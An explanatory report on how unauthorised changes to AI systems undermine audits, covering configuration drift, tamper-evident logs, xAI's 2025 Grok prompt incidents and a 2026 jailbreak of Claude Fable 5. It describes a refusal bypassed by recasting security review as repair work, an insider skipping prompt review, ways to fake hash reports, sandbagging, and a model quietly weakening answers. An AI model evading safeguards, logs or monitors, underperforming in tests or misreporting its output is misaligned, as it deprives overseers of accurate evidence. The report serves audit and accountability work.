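# Unauthorised modification of AI systems and its effect on audit and accountability

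## What an audit certifies and how a modification undermines it

An audit of an AI system is a systematic examination of the system, its development or its behaviour against criteria set in advance. Regulators, customers and insurers rely on audits to check claims they cannot test themselves, such as a company's assurance that its chatbot will not help anyone build a weapon. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of auditor. Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine, external auditors are hired by it, and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, are not hired by it.

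An unauthorised modification is a change to an AI system, or to how it behaves in use, made without approval from whoever was entitled to give it. Such changes matter for auditing because an auditor describes the system as it was during the examination, and people rely on that description afterwards. If the system is modified after the examination, the audit report can still be accurate about the version examined but no longer describe the one in use.

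### The parts of a deployed system

"The model" usually refers to a system with several parts. The central part is the weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how a model turns input into output. The company adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation, and safety classifiers, separate, smaller models that check requests or answers and block dangerous ones. Tools let the system search the web, run code or make a payment. Settings control the rest, such as how many requests a user may send and which of several models handles each one.

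The same weights can therefore behave differently in two products. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a company can materially change the potential for misuse by enabling a tool, relaxing a filter or altering the routing rules for some users at some times of day. They also warn against judging a system by adding up verdicts on its parts. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm inside software that chains many tool calls, and a model with worrying abilities may be low-risk because of the controls around it.

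An auditor examines a single configuration of the system, meaning its weights, instructions, classifiers, tools and settings at one time. Brundage and colleagues call later or unnoticed differences between the audited configuration and the one in production "configuration drift", and they think it can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

### Identity, validity and evidence

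In a sample conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for a modest audit, the auditor tested the system for three weeks through the developer's programming interface and found no evidence that it can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Someone who buys the system six months later wants to know whether the version they are using can do so. The buyer can rely on the auditor's finding only if three conditions hold.

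Identity holds when the system in use is the one the auditor examined. How much has to match depends on the finding. A system's ability to write attack code depends mostly on its weights and tools. Whether it refuses to do so also depends on the system prompt and the classifiers, so more kinds of change can undermine a finding about refusals. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety configuration, and to lapse or drop a grade when one of them materially changes.

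An audit's results are valid if the system behaves in use as it did in the tests. Validity can fail even when nobody has changed the system, because auditors try only a sample of inputs and users supply others. The test may not measure what the auditor thinks it measures, or the test conditions may be very different from those in deployment. A model may also deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging.

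Audit evidence remains reliable when records show who changed or used the system. If those records are lost, an audit finding may still be true, but nobody can tell whether it is or, if it is not, who made it false.

Most audits do not check all of this. Of the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, the lowest takes a few weeks to a few months and costs, by their very uncertain estimate, $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors at that level take the company's statements largely at face value, including its word that the systems they examine are the ones it deploys. Auditors verify this only from the second level up.

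### What an auditor can reach

An auditor's access determines which of these conditions they can check. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only send queries and read the answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal computations. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add outside-the-box access, which covers documentation, code, data, deployment details and the results of the company's own tests.

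"Grey-box" has a less settled meaning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) applies it to a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities behind each word of an answer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which covers investigations after an incident, applies it to a firm that runs someone else's model and holds the logs, prompts and tool records but not the weights. A partial view of the internals helps an auditor judge validity, whereas logs and prompts mostly supply evidence. A report that claims "grey-box access" should specify which meaning applies.

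Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should get, partly because auditors can definitively attribute the answers to the system, while other kinds of evidence are less conclusive. This is true of the system that answered the queries, but it applies to the public's version only if the two are the same, which is hard to establish through a query interface. Casper and colleagues object to relying on black-box access alone for a different reason, which is that an auditor with access to the internals can mount stronger attacks and interpret the model more thoroughly. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Cen and Alur concede that black-box audits have blind spots and often need supplementing. Even with white-box access, an auditor who has inspected a file of weights still has to establish that the same file serves the customers.

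### Who makes the change, and what it touches

Knowing who made a modification, and which part it touched, usually tells you which condition has failed.

| Who | What they typically touch | What breaks |
|---|---|---|
| User | The wording of requests; no stored part | Validity |
| Outsider | Documents and data that the system reads; stolen weights | Validity if the system merely reads planted text; identity if a stored part changes or a stolen copy circulates |
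| Employee | System prompt, classifiers, settings, tools, sometimes weights | Identity; evidence too, if the same person can edit the logs |
| Downstream developer | Weights of a downloaded model; instructions and tools around a hosted one | Identity; often evidence, because the original provider has no records of what happens to a downloaded copy |
| Provider | Any part, often in a routine update | Identity, for every auditor, customer or regulator who did not hear of the update |

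Theft differs from the other cases because it leaves the original system unchanged, so an audit of the hosted service remains accurate. But the thieves hold a copy outside the developer's control, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that they could remove its safety measures by fine-tuning (further training that changes an existing model's weights). The audit's findings about refusals and monitoring do not carry over to that copy.

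Downstream developers do something similar legally when they alter an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. Not all of them intend to weaken the model's safety. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists merging and compressing models, both ordinary engineering, among the changes known to impair safety. An auditor could test altered versions in advance, but testing every possible alteration would take too much computing, and safeguards that withstand one kind of alteration can fail against another.

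The evidence for some of these threats is much stronger than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "tampering" only for interference with a system's development that alters its later behaviour, such as planting a hidden trigger, and says that nobody has established whether this is feasible in practice. Changing a system prompt or a classifier does not require such sophisticated techniques.

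### Why a jailbreak belongs here

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards without changing its weights or code. One could reasonably object that this is use of the system rather than a modification, because every file is unchanged since the audit and the system is still doing what its weights and settings determine.

There is a case for counting a jailbreak as an unauthorised modification. An audit's finding that a system refuses certain requests describes its behaviour, and a working jailbreak makes the system behave differently in use than it did in the tests. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) groups malicious prompts with altered model parameters for a related reason. Both change how the system acts, can go unnoticed, and leave its overseers knowing less about how it works.

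A jailbreak therefore breaks validity but leaves identity intact. Arguably, validity never held, since the weakness was there during the audit and the auditor's tests missed it. Comparing files will not detect a jailbreak, so auditors have to test safeguards under serious attack, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, and someone has to monitor the system in use. If the provider responds to a jailbreak by retraining a classifier, the system in use is no longer the one the auditor examined, and the old findings need checking against the new configuration.

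### Whose approval counts

Suppose an engineer at a provider relaxes a classifier because it keeps blocking chemistry students. If her manager signs off, the provider has authorised the change. But a bank that built a customer assistant on the model may know nothing about it, and a regulator that examined the stricter classifier has not approved the looser one. Whether the change was authorised depends on whose permission was necessary, so when more than one party has a say, it should be described as authorised or unauthorised by a particular party.

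In practice, the rules on when a modified system needs a new assessment are loose. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) says that developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again, but it doesn't define "major". Brundage and colleagues find no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new certification, and the EU AI Act has its own legal term, "substantial modification", for changes that call for a fresh assessment. The Australian Government's *Statement 4*, part of a technical standard for government agencies, is more useful here. It suggests that logs record who made a modification, the rationale, and "under what authority". If the authority is recorded, an outsider can at least see which approval the person relied on and which were missing.

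### Accountability

The political scientist Bovens gives the standard definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. It is a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same test to AI. For an altered system, accountability requires being able to establish what happened, who is answerable and what consequences follow. If the forum cannot establish what happened, it can only guess at a sanction.

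Organisations often lack a clear record of which version of an AI system was running at a given time, even when nobody has hidden anything. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented case in which a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage and the customer complains months later. The bank needs to know which version was answering customers that day, which prompt templates and settings it used, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix and who had approved it. In many current deployments, those facts are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads.

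Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that several organisations may each hold part of the evidence about what went wrong. In their example, also invented, a financial firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted document store, a planted prompt, a model update or weak controls on the payment tool. The firm can search its logs, but only the provider can inspect the model and test for poisoned training. An outside regulator sees only the harmful answers, and may be unable to reproduce even those if the provider has quietly updated the system since.

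### Hashes and tamper-evident logs

Two old tools from computer security, hashes and attestation, help with identity and evidence. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. If a developer publishes the hash of the weights it released, anyone who downloads a copy can compute the copy's hash and check that the two match. Under the UK code, developers are expected to publish hashes for the components they make available to others. Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so they cannot compute a hash of them. This is one reason *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses attestation, in which hardware produces a signed statement of which code and data it is running.

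A tamper-evident log is a record built so that later deletion or alteration can be detected. The usual construction is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. If eₙ is the text of entry n and H is the hash function, the fingerprint of that entry is hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁). A small example, with invented four-character fingerprints in place of the much longer real ones:

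| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March, 09:10. Version 4 released. Approved by the release board. | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 9 March, 22:45. System prompt changed by engineer B. No approval. | 7c1e | b390 |
| 3 | 10 March, 08:00. System prompt restored by engineer A. | b390 | 52fa |

If engineer B deletes entry 2, entry 3 points to a fingerprint, b390, that no longer matches any entry. If B instead changes "engineer B" to "engineer A" in entry 2, that entry's fingerprint is no longer b390 and doesn't match the one recorded in entry 3. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, tested a small software library of this kind in 2,000 randomised trials, and its check flagged every injected change, taking tens of microseconds per recorded event. As Nakrani acknowledges, this result follows from the construction, so the trials mainly confirm that the code works.

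Someone who controls the whole log can still alter entry 2 and recompute every later fingerprint so that the chain looks consistent. Keeping a copy of the latest fingerprint where that person cannot reach it makes the change detectable. An outsider who recorded the fingerprint "52fa" on 10 March will see that the rewritten log ends in a different one. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) suggests storing fingerprints with an outside service at intervals, and notes that none of this requires a public blockchain.

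Hashes alone do not show who wrote an entry, so the writer must also add a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. *AUDITA* (2026), a design for auditing groups of AI agents, builds on PeerReview, an earlier system that combined hashes and signatures. In PeerReview, each computer in a network signed its messages and recorded them in a tamper-evident log, which other computers checked as witnesses. The logs irrefutably linked any detected fault to the computer responsible, and a computer that had behaved correctly could always refute a false accusation. For engineer A in the example above, being able to refute a false accusation may be more valuable than being able to trace a fault.

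No chain or signature can supply a log entry that nobody wrote. If engineer B can change the system prompt without going through the log, the log will still pass every check even though the change is missing from it.

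## An employee changes a chatbot's instructions: Grok in 2025

In May 2025, someone who was apparently an employee of Elon Musk's AI company xAI did roughly what engineer B does in that example. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X, where anyone can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement that someone changed the reply bot's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The new wording directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

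*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate. Grok's reply left out baseball and discussed the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa, for which there is no evidence. Questions about animals and taxes drew similar answers. The baseball reply did not plainly endorse the claim, which it called "highly debated", and it mentioned that South African courts had rejected it. The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before posting its statement late on 15 May.

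In the statement, xAI said that whoever made the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

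### The February change

xAI had blamed a single employee once before. In February 2025, a user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", as VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reported. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes his explanation that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. The company reversed it once users complained, and Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved. "If you ask me, the system is working as it should," he added.

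He had a point, since users could get Grok to display its instructions and the company removed the line when they objected. But it was users who noticed, and Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, eWeek reported. That suggests the February change went through review and nobody objected, whereas in May someone avoided review altogether. The two failures need different fixes, because closing every route around the reviewers would not have helped in February if they had the text in front of them.

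### The July changes came from the company

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI itself publicly rewrote Grok's instructions. Czopek reports that the new lines told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. By the morning of 8 July, users were accusing the chatbot of leaning to the right again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). That day Grok singled out people with surnames like "Steinberg", recommended Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler".

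xAI blamed a different change. In its account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, a software update at about 11 PM on 7 July had accidentally added a set of discarded instructions to the ones Grok was already receiving. The update stayed live for 16 hours. Staff then ran experiments, including ablations (removing parts to see what changes), and traced the behaviour to three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two asked it to follow the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. In threads that already contained hate speech, xAI said, these lines led Grok to reinforce it.

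The published lines may have contributed too. Before xAI gave its explanation, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". After the antisemitic posts, xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from the prompt of Grok 3, the model then in use. Yet The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that Grok 4's prompt had a similar permission, if the claims were well supported. xAI did not publish its experiments, so outsiders cannot tell how much each set of instructions contributed.

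### Approval and harm

The worst replies of the three incidents, which praised Hitler, followed changes that xAI made itself. They were much worse than the off-topic remarks about South Africa, which were strange and inflammatory. The weekend rewrite was deliberate. xAI also released the 7 July update, but "approved" is a slightly awkward label for it because apparently nobody meant to bring back the old instructions.

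February's change is harder to rank because a change that is hard to notice could do more damage over time than an obvious one. It produced nothing shocking, and readers had no reason to suspect that an answer left out a source. If Walls had not looked at the prompt, the instruction might have shaped answers about Musk for months.

The three incidents show that controls on rogue employees leave much of the risk in place, though three incidents at one company can't establish that approved changes are generally worse than unapproved ones. Anyone relying on an earlier audit faces the same problem whether or not a change was approved, because the system in use is no longer the one that was audited.

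### The odds of an audit catching it

If a bad prompt is live for one day and an auditor tests the chatbot on one random day a year, the chance that the test falls on that day is 1 in 365. To have an even chance of catching the change, the auditor would have to test on 183 different days that year. The July update was live for 16 hours, so a single check at a random moment that year would have had about a 1 in 550 chance of catching it.

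These figures overstate how well the audit would work, because they assume that whoever makes the change does not know the test date and that the auditor asks a question that reveals the change. A question about baseball was enough to reveal the May change, but revealing the February change required a question about who spreads misinformation.

An auditor would do better to examine how the company changes its prompts. The altered prompt was live for hours, but the gap that let someone bypass review had presumably existed for much longer. An auditor could have found it on any working day by asking an engineer to try pushing a harmless, unreviewed edit into a test copy of the system. xAI already had a reason to look for such a gap after the February incident.

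### What outsiders could establish

A forum of the kind Bovens describes would have had little information about the May incident. xAI published a start time, a one-sentence description of the change and a list of promises. It did not publish the wording of the change, the change record or the name of the person responsible. VentureBeat pointed out that xAI also did not explain how the change got past the approval process. xAI did not say outright in the statement that an employee was responsible. Readers have to infer this from its promise to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

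Some of the missing detail came from Grok, so it should be treated with caution. In one reply Grok blamed "some rogue employee at xAI". In others, as Nolan and Smith (2025) reported in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, it claimed to have been "instructed by my creators at xAI" to accept the white genocide narrative. The academic and columnist Zeynep Tufekci also got Grok to display what it presented as its exact system prompt, which included such an instruction. Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* says the text may be real but warns that language models are notorious for convincing fabrications. The text may well be genuine, since users had also obtained the February instruction from Grok. But Babuschkin confirmed the February instruction, whereas xAI's statement on the May incident neither confirmed nor denied the text that Tufekci posted.

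xAI also blamed the unauthorised change for a later reply in which Grok doubted that the Nazis had killed around six million Jews, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Without the change's end time, an outsider cannot tell whether the altered prompt was still running when Grok produced the reply, and so cannot check xAI's explanation.

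Outsiders could therefore confirm from screenshots that the replies had appeared, but they had to take the company's word for the cause. There is no public evidence that anyone senior ordered the May change, but xAI released nothing that would let outsiders rule it out. In February, Babuschkin had denied that Musk was involved, but the May statement does not mention Musk.

xAI did not say what happened to the person who changed the prompt in May. Babuschkin said of the employee behind the February change, "We love everyone on the team, and people make mistakes." That is a reasonable way to treat an honest mistake, but it does not establish who is accountable for a review process that failed twice in three months.

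VentureBeat's and Czopek's accounts of the May incident mention no regulatory action, but both appeared too soon to cover a slow inquiry. In response to the July incident, Poland turned to the European Commission over Grok's offensive comments about Polish politicians, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdogan, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that a planned partnership between xAI and the US government also fell through after the "MechaHitler" posts. Poland and Turkey objected to posts that anyone could read, but judging how xAI controls its prompts would have required the company's records.

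### A second approver

xAI described its extra checks on employees only in general terms. The standard measure is two-person approval, in which the software that puts a new prompt into service refuses it until someone other than its author has signed it off. The refusal has to be automatic. If an engineer can still log in to the server and edit the prompt there, the rule depends on the engineer's good behaviour.

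Emergencies complicate this, because nobody may be available to approve a change at three in the morning. One solution is to let one engineer restore a previously approved prompt without sign-off, but not add new text. That covers most emergencies, since the usual response to a bad prompt is to restore the last good one.

A second approver would probably have stopped the May change, if the person making it had no accomplice and no way around the software. It is less clear that one would have stopped the February change, when reviewers missed a line that looks obviously wrong in hindsight. Reviewers have to guess a prompt's effect from its words, which is difficult when one sentence can alter a chatbot's behaviour across millions of conversations. MLOps Community's *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong*, a practitioners' blog post about the May incident, recommends treating a prompt like a new model,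 releasing it in stages and using measurements to decide when to withdraw it.

Testing also has gaps. In its July statement, reposted in full on the personal web page *Groks instructies*, xAI describes testing the bot's system prompt against a range of X users' personas before release. The 7 July update still reached the public, and xAI did not say whether those tests had covered the update, which changed code outside the language model.

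Two-person approval also does not guard against a decision by the company itself. Any number of employees could have approved the rewrite over the 4 July weekend, and an employee may find it hard to reject the owner's wording.

### Logs that the engineers cannot edit

An approval process needs a record that the people who write it cannot alter afterwards. The simplest way to achieve this is for one group to change the prompt and another to keep the log. The deployment software automatically records the old and new text, the account that made the change, the approvers and the time. It sends each entry to a store that another department or an outside firm runs, where nobody can delete old entries. With such a log, xAI could have shown an auditor exactly what changed at 3:15 and when it was reversed, without publicly naming the employee.

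An engineer could still make a change that bypasses the log. To detect this, each server can regularly report a hash of the prompt it is using, and the keeper of the log can compare it with the hash of the last approved version. An unapproved edit would then show up as a mismatch at the next report, however the engineer had gained access. But an engineer who also controlled the reporting software could fake the reports, and an outsider who distrusts the company's servers would need stronger proof of what is running, such as attestation from sealed hardware.

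### The monitoring team

The first serious test of the promised round-the-clock monitoring came in July, when Grok praised Hitler in public. By xAI's account, the faulty update went live at about 11 PM, staff noticed bad replies "on the morning of July 8", and they switched the bot off at about 3:13 PM. In its statement, the company mentions monitoring by technical staff and feedback from users, but doesn't say whether the new team was already working.

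Monitoring can only shorten an incident, and it works best when the bad answers are easy to spot. Staff watching for hate speech would have had little chance of noticing February's change, which made Grok leave information out. The monitoring team also works for xAI, so it improves the company's response but gives outsiders no evidence.

### Publishing the prompt

Publication is the only one of the three remedies that outsiders can examine directly, and it has had some success. Anyone could read July's "politically incorrect" line before the worst replies appeared. On 15 July, xAI changed Grok 4's instructions to stop it from searching for Musk's opinions. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found the new wording in the public repository and quoted the added line, which told Grok to base its responses on independent analysis. In February, by contrast, outsiders had depended on screenshots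 and Babuschkin's confirmation.

Publishing a prompt doesn't prove that the same prompt is running. xAI blamed the July incident on lines that old code added to the prompt on its way to the model. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison notes that the line about offending the politically correct appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. Someone at xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison suggested that it should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes into service. That would prevent honest lapses, but an insider who bypasses the normal release process would also bypass the automatic update.

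Asking a chatbot for its prompt is not a reliable way to learn its instructions. Willison first thought that the instructions for Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, were being deliberately withheld. He then added that a display fault might be the cause, or that the text users had extracted might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found by a web search. He concluded that it was impossible to tell.

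The repository was also incomplete. 404 Media found that Grok's website exposed prompts for several personas, one of which had instructions to convince users that conspiracy theories are true. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's report card on AI companies, does not include these personas in its list of published prompts.

xAI still discloses more than most of its competitors. Of the nine companies in the Index, seven publish no system prompts for their deployed models. The other exception is Anthropic, which publishes the prompts for its Claude website and apps and keeps a log of changes, but leaves out the descriptions of the model's tools. xAI has also signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, which asks for the system prompt in a report on the model.

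xAI seems to have stopped updating the repository in 2026. The Future of Life Institute says the company releases its prompts "regularly", but the same entry, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026, dates the last update to December 2025. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an undated page that tracks the repository, rates it inactive and lists its last change as six months old.

Grok's prompt probably changed while the repository stayed the same, since the product had new versions. A volunteers' collection, *System Prompts Leaks*, includes a prompt for Grok 4.2, a version missing from the Institute's list of what xAI had published. The collection is weak evidence of what Grok 4.2 was running, since leaked text can be incomplete or invented, and the public repository contained nothing to compare it with.

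## A jailbreak takes a model off the market: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The changes to Grok's instructions altered the system itself, but in June 2026 a jailbreak led to another chatbot's withdrawal even though nobody had altered any of its files. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards and went on general release.

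Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public, so any audit conclusion that Fable 5 was safe to release depended heavily on those safeguards.

### What testers found before release

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to bypass the model's safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. A narrow jailbreak unblocks only a specific behaviour, so an attacker who needs help with several stages of an attack may have to find several.

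*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports, citing Anthropic's own documentation, that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days. CNAS does not report how many kinds of request this unblocked, so the finding does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's claim. In April, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

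Anthropic said at launch that it probably could not make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Such a proof doesn't show how much time and skill an attacker would need to find a prompt that works, which is what testers try to estimate.

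### The Amazon report and the directive

Researchers at Amazon found the bypass that led to the suspension. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who said that Anthropic was not paying her. According to her account, quoted in Willison (2026), the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

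It is less clear how the report reached the government. Spokes Wiki's *US export-control ban on Anthropic models (June 2026)* (2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it, but this is a weak source that relies on second-hand press reports. CNAS writes that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, whereas Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

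At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison, who was running a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 that evening.

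On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier.

### An export law applied to a safeguard

The Commerce Department had not released its letter by 17 June, when ClearanceJobs published *AI Developer Anthropic Disabled Its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Platforms* (2026). HEAL Security describes two legal bases for the order. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require export licences where the risk of diversion to military intelligence is unacceptable. According to HEAL Security, the department had never before used that section of the Act against a commercially available AI model.

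Export law governs who may receive a technology, so it is poorly suited to dealing with a faulty safeguard. Fable 5's safeguards had the same weakness whether the user was American or French. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users did not need a jailbreak because they already had the version with fewer safeguards.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need checks on users' nationality. Such checks might have let Anthropic keep Fable 5 running for Americans, but they would not have fixed the jailbreak.

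### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. Many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the openly available Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. Moussouris judged that the report showed "the model working as intended" for defenders, who need to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also described the jailbreak as minor "at most", though Techzine admitted knowing little about the specifics.

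These comparisons are good evidence that weaker models could also find the flaws in the report, but much weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. The researchers had used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, and a very strong model may do no better than a weak one when the flaws are easy to find. A more informative test would be to apply the technique to code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, and check whether Fable 5 finds them. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it does not describe such a test.

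### The case for suspending the model, and against

The administration has said little in public beyond attributing the report to a "highly credible trusted partner", a phrase quoted by CNAS, but its security argument can be inferred. Fable 5 contained the Mythos model and had been public for three days, and officials had no established way to find out how far the bypass extended. They could reverse a suspension, but not a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. CNAS also writes that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. If so, officials may have sought a quicker remedy first.

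Anthropic objected to how the government made the decision and to the standard it applied. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter and had so far provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. It also argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, it said, so applying that standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

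The argument about the standard is strong, because regulators cannot use a test that every product fails to decide which products to withdraw. But the argument depends on the jailbreak being narrow, and officials had only Anthropic's word and a few days of evidence for that. A short suspension during an independent check would have been easier to defend than an open-ended one with no published conditions for lifting it.

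Technical severity may not have been the only consideration. Willison quotes an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

### Safety margins

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Its classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which professional testers also do. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign uses include ordinary debugging. Anthropic would prefer to allow much of the low-risk dual-use work, but it deliberately blocks a large fraction of it.

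Anthropic calls this band of blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin. A classifier infers intent from text and will sometimes be wrong. If it blocks everything that does not look clearly safe, it misses fewer dangerous requests but refuses more people with legitimate work. Fable 5 had a wider margin than any of Anthropic's earlier models.

In a minor jailbreak, a request gets past the classifier but falls within the margin, so the answer is unlikely to help an attacker. Anthropic puts every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June in this group. It distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unblock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unblock a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

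The margin complicates audits of safeguards. If auditors count every bypass as a failure, a provider with a wide margin can look worse than one that never blocked the request. If Fable 5 had allowed routine code reviews from the start, the Amazon researchers would have had much less to bypass. Auditors therefore need to record what each bypass obtained as well as the number of bypasses they found.

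The exploit demonstration is harder to classify than the routine flaws. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks automatic exploit generation, yet it classes what the Amazon researchers obtained as routine defensive work. Both descriptions can be reasonable, because a script that tests whether a repair works may have to attempt the attack. The difference is what the user intends to do with the script, which a classifier cannot detect.

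### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier during the suspension and says the classifier blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

A rate like this is a poor guide to how a persistent attacker would fare. If exactly 99% of attempts failed and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 69 times would have an even chance of getting through at least once, since 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. In practice, attempts are not independent, and dozens of blocked requests from one account should attract attention. The figure also covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block an untried variation.

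The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, so outsiders cannot weigh this drawback against the benefit. Users see a notice when Fable 5 blocks a request. Constellation Research's *Anthropic shuts down Fable 5, Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic had moved to more transparent safeguards of this kind after Fable 5 had weakened some answers without disclosing it.

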